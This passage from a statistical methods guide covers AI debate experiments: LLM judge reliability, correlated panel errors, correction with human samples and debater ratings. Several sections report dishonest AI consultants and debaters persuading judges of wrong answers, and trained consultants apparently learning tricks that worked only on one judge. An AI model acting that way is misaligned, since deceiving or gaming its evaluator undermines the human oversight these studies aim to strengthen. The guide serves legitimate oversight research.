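The ICC has the same two versions, usually labelled "consistency" and "absolute agreement". It can also describe the reliability of either one judge or the average of a panel, and the two values can be very different.

### What a pooled reliability of 0.85 means for one rater

Messing compared LLM judges with nine people who rated 50 AI responses about state institutions, deciding which of two countries each response favoured. The ICC for the nine raters together was 0.85. A formula from classical test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, converts the reliability R of a panel of k raters into the reliability of one:

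R ÷ (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.85 ÷ (9 − 8 × 0.85) = 0.39.

Messing also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. Alpha describes individual raters, so the two published figures are consistent. The same calculation gives a reliability of 0.65 for three raters and 0.76 for five. Labels from one rater per response would be less than half as reliable as the 0.85 figure suggests.

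Messing used the majority vote of the nine raters as the correct answer. LLM judges matched it 76% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84% depending on the judge, the wording of its instructions and the temperature. They did worse on responses where their verdicts varied more between these set-ups (r = −0.68). This correlation is partly a matter of arithmetic, because when the set-ups split evenly on a response, accuracy on it has to be 50%. Disagreement between set-ups can help identify doubtful verdicts, but not errors that every set-up makes.

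### Statistics that describe the responses instead of the judge

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that reliability statistics that need only one judge, one round of judging and no correct answers can't isolate how well the judge is doing. They are tempting for LLM judges because they need so little data.

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short answers to science questions, each against a checklist of ten claims, and decided whether the answer contained each claim. Zhu had built the answers from known claims, so the correct verdicts were certain. One of the statistics was KR-20, the version of coefficient alpha for yes-or-no items:

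KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) ÷ s²)

Here K is the number of checklist items, p is the share of answers that meet a given item, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. KR-20 is high when answers that meet one item tend to meet the others.

The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the items. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which a perfect judge would have given, so the low value is not evidence of a poor judge. KR-20 was low because of how Zhu constructed the answers: those that contained one claim were only slightly more likely to contain another.

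The figures are nearly identical partly by coincidence. If the judge had made its mistakes independently, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but the mistakes tended to occur in the same answers, which raised KR-20 again. When Zhu ran simulations that kept the error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu also tested a version of the dependability index for pass-or-fail decisions, Φ(λ), where λ is the pass mark. The index is the average squared distance of true scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for observed scores. It lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability. At a pass mark of five items, the judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision 93% of the time, while the index was 0.60. Computed from the correct verdicts, the index was 0.54, so a perfect judge would have scored lower than the real one.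 This can happen because the index treats the ten items as a sample from a longer possible checklist and counts variation from the choice of items as error.

The 93% accuracy figure leaves out 30 of the 210 answers because the judge's output for them did not contain ten readable verdicts. If each of these counts as a wrong decision, accuracy falls to 80%. Debate experimenters should decide in advance how to count unreadable verdicts and report how many there were.

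Right-or-wrong verdicts in a debate experiment make the problem with reliability coefficients worse. If judges are always right on half the questions and guess on the other half, their accuracy is 75% and the coefficient for a single judge is 0.33. If they have a 97% chance of being right on every question, the coefficient is zero, because no question is harder than any other. A better protocol can therefore have a lower reliability coefficient. Experimenters who want to compare protocols should look at accuracy and the variance components, and use the coefficients only to assess how well verdicts distinguish between the chosen objects of measurement.

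Zhu recommends evaluating the judge by either comparing its verdicts with correct ones or varying its instructions and measuring how much the verdicts change. Repeating the same instructions isn't enough, because it only measures randomness in how the model picks its words.

### Item response models

Item response theory, also from educational testing, models each answer as the result of the pupil's ability and the properties of the question. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to LLM judges. The text being scored takes the place of the pupil, and the judge's instructions take the place of the question. Seven LLMs scored texts or images with four versions of their instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. For each version, the probability that the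 judge gives a score of at least k is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here θ is the hidden quality of the text, which is the same for all four versions. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of at least k. The slope α measures how strongly the score responds to quality.

In a debate experiment, θ could be how strongly a transcript favours answer A, with a separate α and β for each judge. A judge with α = 2 and β = 0 chooses A 88% of the time when θ is 1, and 12% of the time when θ is −1. With α = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. An item response model can therefore separate a judge's lean towards one answer (β) from how strongly the judge responds to the evidence (α). The logistic mixed-effects model used by Michael and colleagues lets judges differ in overall accuracy but has no equivalent of α.

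These extra details depend on strong assumptions. The model has only one dimension of quality, so it can't represent one judge who cares about quotations and another who cares about logic. It also assumes that scores are independent once θ is known, which is doubtful when one LLM scores the same text four times with nearly identical instructions. If the LLM makes the same mistake each time, the model counts the mistake as four pieces of evidence and understates the uncertainty in θ.

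The model doesn't tie θ to the truth either. If a judge overrates long answers under all four versions, their estimated quality will be too high. Choi and colleagues deal with this by comparing the estimates with human ratings, but only for judges that pass their consistency checks.

One of those checks requires at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates to reflect real differences rather than uncertainty. They interpret a lower figure as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that the percentage also falls when the texts are similar in quality, however good the judge is. The objection seems right, so the same judge could pass on one set of debates and fail on another.

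### Why panels of judges stop improving

If judges make mistakes independently, a majority of three judges who are each right 80% of the time is right 90% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 98%. But judges who read about the same question often make the same mistake. The table compares independent judges with two simple kinds of dependence. In the first, judges are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% on the other half. In the second, one question in ten is so misleading that only 8% of judges get it right, while 88% get each of the other questions right.

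| | Independent mistakes | Half the questions harder | One question in ten misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges' mistakes | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of one judge | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 86% | 87% |
| Majority of nine | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Unlimited judges | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Accuracy improves more slowly with added judges on harder questions, but a large enough panel still gets them right because each judge is right more often than not. On the misleading questions, adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely, and rotating the judges doesn't help.

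Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the problem with an effective number of votes. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, n judges are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent ones. However many judges there are, the result can never exceed 1 ÷ φ. Kohli had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

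The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best member, Qwen3-32B. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. Human annotators' mistakes were more independent, and the annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on Kohli's three datasets. However, Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the LLMs' shared mistakes may have been defensible readings. Judges' mistakes might be less correlated in debate experiments with clear correct answers.

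In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Mistakes had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding the same model with new instructions. The panel still beat each of its members, which shows that a panel worth few independent votes can be useful. The limit on a panel's accuracy depends on how many questions most of its judges get wrong, so it can't be predicted from the number of independent votes.

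### Pooling human verdicts on debates

Khan and colleagues pooled the four to eight human verdicts they had for each question and protocol. They estimated the accuracy of each panel size by averaging over all possible panels of that size. Weighting each verdict by the judge's confidence worked best. In debates, this raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, reaching 98% with six votes. With only 47 questions, 98% means about one wrong answer, so the true figure could easily be several points lower.

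If six fully independent judges were each right 88% of the time, their majority verdict, with ties broken at random, would be right about 99% of the time. The human judges came close to this figure, although the confidence weights make the comparison inexact. Each had read a different transcript, which probably helped.

Khan and colleagues also took the majority of repeated verdicts by GPT-4-Turbo on the same transcript. Under debate, three votes raised accuracy by four percentage points, and more votes did not raise it further. One would expect this if part of the error came from the transcript or the judge's fixed habits, which stay the same between repeats. Under consultancy, majority voting lowered accuracy slightly. If a lying consultant convinces the judge more often than not, majority voting makes the lie succeed even more often.

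Carro and colleagues likewise found that voting raised accuracy for human judges but made no significant difference for LLM judges, so it seems risky to assume that voting will help a panel of LLMs as much as a panel of people.

### When LLM judges can stand in for people

Whether an LLM judge is a good substitute for a human judge depends on what the experimenters want to learn. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with both kinds of judge, so an experiment with only LLM judges would have shown which protocol was better. But it would have underestimated human accuracy under debate, which was 88%, compared with 76% for LLM judges.

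In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%, but the results for LLM judges were mixed. One likely reason is that several of the LLMs, when not given any false beliefs, already got about 85% or more of the answers right before the debate. A judge who mostly knows the answers has little to learn from a debate and can still be talked out of them. An LLM that stands in for human judges should therefore start with roughly the same knowledge as they do, as well as make similar mistakes.

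An LLM judge that stands in for human judges should find the same arguments persuasive as they do. Khan and colleagues' LLM judges rated Claude 2.1 as a much more persuasive debater than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but human judges were about equally accurate with either. A study of debaters' skill that used only LLM judges would probably have exaggerated the difference between the two debaters for human judges.

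High reliability among LLM judges would not settle any of this, but combining them with people can be useful. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two people and seven LLMs mark 120 essays in Chinese by 30 students. The people were more reliable overall, but combining human and LLM marks improved reliability.

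### Correcting LLM verdicts with a sample of human ones

Experimenters who can't get human verdicts on every debate can collect them for a random subset and use these to correct the LLM judge's results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a software package that does this using prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the experimenters want to know how accurate people would be on 1,000 debates, but can pay for human verdicts on only 100, chosen at random. An LLM judge is right on 78% of all 1,000 debates. On the random 100, the LLM is right on 76% and people are right on 85%, so the LLM's accuracy is nine points lower than theirs. Adding those nine points to the LLM's 78% gives an estimate of 87% for human accuracy on all 1,000 debates.

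Equivalently, the calculation starts with the human result of 85% and adds two points because the LLM did two points worse on the subset than overall, which suggests that the subset was slightly harder than average. If the LLM's mistakes are only weakly related to people's, this adjustment mostly adds noise. The version Arawjo uses therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate would be 86%.

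The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between human and LLM verdicts. With m human verdicts out of N debates, the estimate is about as precise as one from

m ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − m ÷ N))

human verdicts alone. If ρ² is 0.4, the 100 human verdicts are worth about 156. Arawjo recommends aiming for at least this value, and considers an LLM judge not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2.

This may be hard to achieve in debate experiments. For the two judges in the example who agreed on 80% of 100 debates, the correlation between their verdicts, scored as right or wrong, was 0.375, so ρ² is only 0.14. If one judge were a person and the other an LLM, adding the LLM's verdicts would make 100 human verdicts about as informative as 115. The higher kappa of 0.60 is the wrong figure to use here because it measures agreement on the choice between A and B, and the experimenters want to estimate accuracy.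 They should calculate ρ² from right-or-wrong verdicts before paying for thousands of LLM verdicts.

The correction is necessary even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A bias that affects one condition more than another looks like a real difference between them, and collecting more LLM scores makes that difference look more certain.

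Another simulated example compares two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. The LLM judge preferred longer texts, and the better version wrote shorter ones. On the LLM's scores alone, the better version was 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. After correction with human scores for 15 items under each version, it was 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The LLM's agreement with the human scores had looked good, with an ICC of 0.83. A similar error could occur in a debate experiment if an LLM judge trusted consultants more than human judges do, which would distort the consultancy results but not the debate results.

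The correction works only if the experimenters choose the subset at random. They also have to adjust the LLM's instructions using other data, or the LLM will look better on the subset than it is. To compare two protocols on the same questions, they need human verdicts under both protocols for every question in the subset, and the two verdicts on each question have to come from different people.

Arawjo recommends 30 or more human labels per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. These sample sizes control the error rates but don't guarantee a precise estimate. If human verdicts under debate and consultancy differ on 30% of questions, 30 questions give a standard error of about ten percentage points for the difference, and a mediocre LLM judge would reduce it only slightly. The usual formulas also treat the human verdicts as independent, so if they all come from a handful of people, experimenters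 still have to allow for differences between judges.

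## Measuring the effects of debaters and questions

A verdict has one judge but two debaters, and whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If judges usually pick debater X's answer, X may be persuasive, may have faced weak opponents, or may have argued more often for the true answer, which is usually easier to defend. The model for one verdict avoided these problems by giving each pair of debaters a single effect, D. Experimenters who want to know what each debater contributes have to split D up.

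### From win rates to ratings

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for paired comparisons in 1952. Each debater i has a skill sᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The logit of the win probability is therefore the difference in skill. Equally skilled debaters each win half the time. The win probability depends only on this difference, so experimenters set one debater's skill to zero and measure the others against it. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula in different units, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points.

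The model can predict matches that nobody has held. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both matches. Multiplying these odds gives 2.25 to 1 for X against Z, or a win rate of 69%. This fails if skill has more than one dimension, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates about short stories and held a round-robin tournament between versions saved during training. According to the ratings, the earliest version would win 31% of debates against an average opponent and the final version 67%. These figures imply that the final version should beat the earliest 82% of the time, and the reported figure is 82.5%. This is an easy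 test of whether debaters fit on one scale, because versions from one training run probably differ mainly in how well they argue. Debaters with different styles might not fit on one scale.

### Adding the side each debater argued

Suppose debater i argues for the correct answer and debater j for the wrong one. The simplest way to allow for the side is to add a constant h, the advantage of having the truth on one's side:

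logit of the probability that the judge is right = h + sᵢ − sⱼ.

Suppose h is 1 and X is half a logit more skilled than Y. When X defends the correct answer, the judge is right 82% of the time. When Y defends it, the judge is right 62% of the time, so X wins the other 38%. Averaged over both sides, X wins 60% of its debates with Y. If X had always defended the correct answer, it would have won 82%, and most of its lead would have come from its side, not its skill. Khan and colleagues therefore had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides, as did Arnesen and colleagues.

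In self-play, where copies of one model debate each other, sᵢ and sⱼ are equal and cancel. The judge is right 73% of the time whether the copies are of X or Y, and each copy wins half its debates if the sides alternate, so no number of these debates can show that X is better than Y.

This version of the model also implies that judge accuracy in self-play is the same for every debater, which turned out to be false. Khan and colleagues fixed this by giving each debater two ratings, cᵢ for defending correct answers and wᵢ for defending wrong ones. When debater i defends the correct answer against debater j, the logit of the probability that the judge is right is cᵢ − wⱼ. An example with three invented debaters illustrates the difference.

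| Debater | c | w | Win rate against P | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 57% | 88% |
| R | 1 | 1 | 62% | 50% |

Q is better than P at defending the truth, and R is better than P at defending falsehoods. Both beat P, but judges are right far more often in debates between copies of Q than in debates between copies of R, where they do no better than guessing. Win rate rises with both c and w, but self-play accuracy depends only on c − w. A fourth debater with c = 3 and w = 2 would have the same self-play accuracy as P but beat P 84% of the time.

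Training a model to win debates could therefore make judges more or less accurate, and this can only be settled by experiment. Arnesen and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters' win rate increased. They also trained consultants. The judge sided with the first version of the consultant 36% of the time and with the last version about half the time, but was no more accurate with the last than with the first.

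### Adding the judge and the question

The full model for a debate between i and j is

logit of the probability that the judge is right = α(cᵢ − wⱼ) + u + q + bx.

Here u is how good this judge is at finding the right answer regardless of who is debating, and q is how much the question favours the true side. The variable x is 1 if the correct answer comes first and −1 if it comes second, so b is the judge's bias towards the first position. The slope α measures how strongly the judge responds to differences between debaters, much like the slope in the item response model. Experimenters have to fix one judge's slope at 1 and one debater's rating at zero, because otherwise many sets of values would fit the data equally well.

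Without the slope, lme4 can fit the model with ordinary random effects:

```
correct ~ position + (1 | honest_debater) + (1 | dishonest_debater)
          + (1 | judge) + (1 | question)
```

The estimates for `dishonest_debater` have the opposite sign to w, because a persuasive dishonest debater makes correct verdicts less likely. The package also treats a debater's two ratings as unrelated, although a model that argues well for the truth probably argues well for falsehoods too. With few debaters, it is safer to treat the ratings as fixed effects. If every debate is self-play, the honest and dishonest debaters are always the same model, so the software can estimate only the difference c − w for each model.

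### A tournament under three judges

Khan and colleagues held the largest tournament of this kind between December 2023 and January 2024, with models that are now obsolete. They built 20 debaters from four LLMs. Some debaters wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument and used the one that a preference model, GPT-4-Turbo, rated most persuasive ("best of 32"). Others revised their arguments after reading critiques. Each debater played four matches, mostly against opponents of similar strength, and each match covered 291 questions.

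With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then ran self-play debates on 400 other questions, and the judge was right more often when the debater had a higher tournament rating.

They also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates. The table shows four of the 40 matches, with the first debater's win rate under each judge and the implied Elo difference.

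| Match | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 2.1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 82% (262) | 75% (188) | 70% (144) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 with critiques, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 2 | 83% (274) | 76% (197) | 71% (156) |
| Claude 2.1 with critiques against GPT-3.5-Turbo, single draft | 87% (323) | 79% (227) | 71% (151) |
| Claude 2.1, best of 8, against Claude 2.1, best of 4 with critiques | 51% (6) | 47% (−21) | 44% (−42) |

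In the first three matches, the Elo gap under Claude 2.1 is 70% to 72% of the gap under GPT-4-Turbo, and the gap under GPT-3.5-Turbo is about half. A separate slope for each judge describes this well, with roughly 1 for GPT-4-Turbo, 0.7 for Claude 2.1 and 0.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges for every debater. The difference between good and bad debaters had less effect on the weaker judges' decisions, so an Elo gap measured under one judge can't be compared directly with a gap measured under another.

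In the fourth match, unlike the others, the leading debater changes with the judge, which no positive slope can produce. One close match might be chance, but the rankings moved in the same direction. Claude 2.1 with the best of 16 drafts came fourth under GPT-4-Turbo, seventh under Claude 2.1 and eighth under GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues think this happened because GPT-4-Turbo had picked the drafts, which selected for arguments it would rate highly as a judge. In the model for one verdict, this is a DJ interaction, and it came from how the experimenters had built the debaters. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that judges preferred debaters based on the same LLM as themselves.

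In a further test, GPT-4-Base picked the drafts instead of GPT-4-Turbo, which still judged. Self-play accuracy was lower and increased less clearly with the debaters' ratings. Khan and colleagues reused the old ratings rather than holding a new tournament, so some debaters may have been weaker than their ratings suggested. Still, part of a debater's apparent skill seems to be a good fit with one judge. This fit does not explain the whole effect, because accuracy also rose with debater strength under the two judges that had not picked the drafts.

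Arnesen and colleagues found that debaters' win rates transferred to a new judge much better than consultants' did. They trained both against a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge and then had an ordinary GPT-4o judge them again. Across saved versions of the models, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in a consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

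Experimenters who train or select debaters using one judge's decisions should report results from at least one other judge. Otherwise they can't tell general debating skill from skill at persuading that particular judge.

### How much the true side helps

Consultancy has no opponent, so how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer directly shows the effect of the side. The figures below are from the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues. The 88% follows from the other two figures in its row if honest and dishonest consultancies were equally common.

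| Consultant | Accepted when honest | Accepted when dishonest | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88% | 40% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 80% |

The human consultants were more persuasive than GPT-4 on both sides, but their advantage was greater when they lied. On the logit scale, the gap between honest and dishonest consultants was 2.4 for humans and 2.9 for GPT-4, so judges did worse with the more persuasive consultants.

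Judges were right more often when GPT-4 consultants lied (87%) than when they argued honestly (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie but may keep doubting an honest consultant even when they never catch one. The difference may also be due to chance, because there were only 76 GPT-4 consultancies. With about 38 honest and 38 dishonest ones, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point difference runs from about −5 to 31 points.

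The clumsiness was specific to GPT-4 as it was then, with one set of instructions. Khan and colleagues showed soon afterwards that it could be partly fixed. When their consultants picked the most persuasive of several drafts, dishonest consultants improved more than honest ones, and judge accuracy fell. They attribute this to chatbot training, which had already made the models good at defending correct answers and so left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

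Some debaters assigned a wrong answer concede instead of arguing for it. Khan and colleagues saw this often enough to design their instructions around it. If a model always conceded when assigned the wrong answer, judge accuracy would be 100%, but only because the model refused to argue for that answer. They therefore chose instructions that raised the debaters' win rate across both sides, rather than ones that raised judge accuracy, and gave the honest and dishonest debaters the same instructions. Experimenters should also count concessions and check whether the result holds without those debates, although the remaining debates may be those where the wrong answer is easier to defend.

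*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer might defend it as effectively as an opponent defends the right one. If belief makes a debater more persuasive, as the title claims, then h includes both the advantage of having better evidence for the true answer and the advantage of arguing for it with more conviction. To separate them, experimenters can ask each debater model for its own answer before assigning sides, and add a term for whether the assigned side matches that answer. They need enough questions that the debater gets wrong, or belief and truth will nearly always coincide.

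### Five pairings of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues (2026) did not assign sides. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming or logic problem. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and explains why. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge always sees the whole problem and the solution. A Bradley–Terry model doesn't apply here because the proposer and critic can agree, in which case both are right or both are wrong.

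The outcome is macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 for incorrect solutions combines the share of a judge's "incorrect" verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect solutions that the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent F1 for correct solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything gets 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41. This matters because consultants tend to make judges accept more solutions, both correct and incorrect.

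The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, on a 100-point scale. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the claims, according to a review of transcripts.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain (95% interval) | Judge checked claims: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
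| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

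Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions: the critic spots wrong solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less once a critic was present.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of each outcome. In one, the program had to construct a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes, and the proposer's test for impossible inputs was too weak. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample inputs and accepted the solution. When a critic supplied an impossible input, the judge traced it and changed the verdict. In the other, gpt-oss-120B's program failed when the input was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge dismissed the objection and wrote a table of checks that wrongly showed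 the program handling 0 as a special case.

The proposal is that the benefit of debate depends on the combination of debater and judge. Statistically, this would be an interaction between protocol, debater and judge, which the model for one verdict leaves in its remainder, e. Five pairings are very few for estimating such an interaction, let alone explaining it. Even a characteristic unrelated to the benefit of debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three pairings that gained from debate above the two that didn't. Elasky and colleagues looked at four characteristics: the judge's own problem-solving ability, how much better the debater model is at checking solutions than at writing them, the critic's lead over the judge, and the judge's checking. If four such characteristics were independent, at least one would fit perfectly by chance about a third of the time. The task could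 also explain the pattern, since both logic pairings gained but only one of the three code pairings did.

More convincing evidence comes from a follow-up in which they kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates and changed only the judge or its instructions.

| Judge | Instructions | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14 points |
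| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2 points |

The debates were identical in all four rows, so the debater can't explain the differences. The score under debate hardly changed, and the gain shrank because judges did better without the critic. The first condition predicts this, since the critic can add only what the judge would otherwise have missed. The gain also depends on how the judge is instructed in the baseline. Half of the original 14-point gain disappeared when the experimenters deleted instructions telling the judge to be sceptical, which had made the smaller judge reject too many correct solutions under consultancy.

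The second condition has no comparable test. In the five pairings, the two conditions always held or failed together, so the data can't show whether checking matters once the critic is better than the judge. The example with the input of 0 suggests that it does, but it is a single transcript. Experimenters could give the gpt-oss-20B judge critiques from a much stronger critic. If the judge summarized them without checking and still improved, the second condition would not be necessary. Crossing several debaters with several judges would test both conditions more thoroughly, but would probably need many more than five pairings.

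### What makes a question difficult

The question term q combines at least four things: how hard the true answer is to defend, what the judge already knows, the question's topic, and whether the official answer is right.

Some questions are hard only under one protocol. Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions in which human judges had picked the wrong answer. In 26% of the debates among them, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences from the text. For consultancies, the figures were 5% and 4%, and the usual problem was that the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A set of questions whose answers are easy to support with quotations would therefore probably favour debate. This part of a question's difficulty belongs in the interaction PQ and does not cancel when both protocols use the same questions.

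Prior knowledge depends on both the judge and the question. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, as one would hope with obscure science fiction stories. But people who received only the questions and possible answers about similar stories from Khan and colleagues were right 60% of the time, evidently because some wrong answers sound wrong even to someone who hasn't read the story.

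How much a debate improves judges' accuracy depends on what they already know. Suppose a debate corrects 70% of the judges who start with the wrong answer and misleads 10% of those who start with the right one. If 60% are right at the start, 82% are right at the end. If 85% are right at the start, 87% are right at the end, so the gain falls from 22 points to two even though the debate changes minds at the same rates. Carro and colleagues therefore count changes of mind in each direction separately. Experimenters can also add the logit of each judge's initial probability to the model as a fixed effect.

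Clustering by topic makes debater and story effects harder to separate when the debaters are human, because people have to read each story before debating it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, usually two or three participants read each story and debated its questions, and the others judged. If judges did badly on one story, the story may have been difficult or its debaters may have been weak. Experimenters can separate these explanations only if each debater argues about several stories with different partners. This problem doesn't arise with LLM debaters, because they can read every story.

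### Arguable questions and wrong answer keys

Judge accuracy is measured against the official answer, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues checked this by asking the debaters, who had read the story, to rate the official answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). The debaters chose 3, meaning the question was arguable, in 10% of cases, and 1 or 2 in another 3%. If judges can only guess on arguable questions and are always marked wrong when the official answer is incorrect, the highest possible accuracy is about 92%. Michael and colleagues put this limit at 92.5%.

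The 84% accuracy under human debate looks better when measured against that ceiling. Khan and colleagues use a measure called performance gap recovered, which divides the improvement over an unaided judge by the largest improvement possible. If unaided judges are right half the time, human debate recovered 34 of a possible 42.5 points, or 80%, and human consultancy recovered 56%.

The ceiling is probably too low. Michael and colleagues tagged 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates as due to bad questions, which seems to be three verdicts out of 24. Three mistakes in 154 debates lower accuracy by about two points, much less than the 7.5 points the ceiling allows. This is probably because judges only had to pick the answer the question's writer had in mind, which they could often guess even when the question was arguable. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debaters may have guessed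 this way. The tags are also incomplete, because nobody looked for bad questions among the verdicts that counted as right.

Bad questions also make protocols look more alike. The better protocol has no advantage on arguable questions where judges can only guess, and it scores lower where the answer key is wrong because its judges choose the right answer more often. With 10% arguable questions and 3% wrong keys, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 10 × (0.87 − 0.03) = 8.4 points. Adding questions of the same quality would not correct this.

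A correct answer key can still be a poor test of a debate. Elasky and colleagues tried maths problems marked only on the final answer, and found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic who points out a false step in such a solution is making a valid objection, but a judge who rejects the solution because of it is marked wrong. Elasky and colleagues think marking schemes that give credit for each step would suit debate better.

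Debates can help find bad questions. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues noticed mismatches between the problem descriptions and the tests that decide whether a program is correct, and produced a corrected version of the benchmark. However, experimenters who recheck only the verdicts that debate judges got wrong will remove mistakes from debate's record but not from the other protocols' records. They should recheck either every question or a random sample, without knowing which answers the judges chose.

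## Choosing how many judges, questions and debaters to use

With rough values for the variance components, experimenters can estimate how precise an experiment will be before running it. This calculation is called a design study. The one below is for the rotated design, in which each judge decides half the questions under debate and the other half under consultancy. It first assumes that one model does all the arguing and that the conclusion applies only to that model.

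### The variance of a protocol difference

As before, judges' general skill and question difficulty raise both protocols' averages equally and cancel in the difference, while the protocol-by-judge and protocol-by-question effects remain. Everything else that doesn't cancel goes into a remainder, σ²rest, which combines the judge-by-question interaction, differences between transcripts and chance in the judge's decision. If every verdict has its own transcript, the earlier formula for the variance of the difference becomes

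2 × (σ²PJ ÷ judges + σ²PQ ÷ questions + σ²rest ÷ verdicts per protocol).

Mulder (2017), in *planning for precision*, derives the same formula for psychology experiments from the expected mean squares and extends it to more than two conditions.

### An illustrative experiment

As an invented example, suppose judges are right about 80% of the time, so the variance of a single verdict is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Let σ²PJ be 0.002, σ²PQ be 0.010 and σ²rest be 0.130. The other 0.018 comes from judges' general skill and question difficulty, which cancel. With these values, the gain from debate has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across judges and 14 points across questions.

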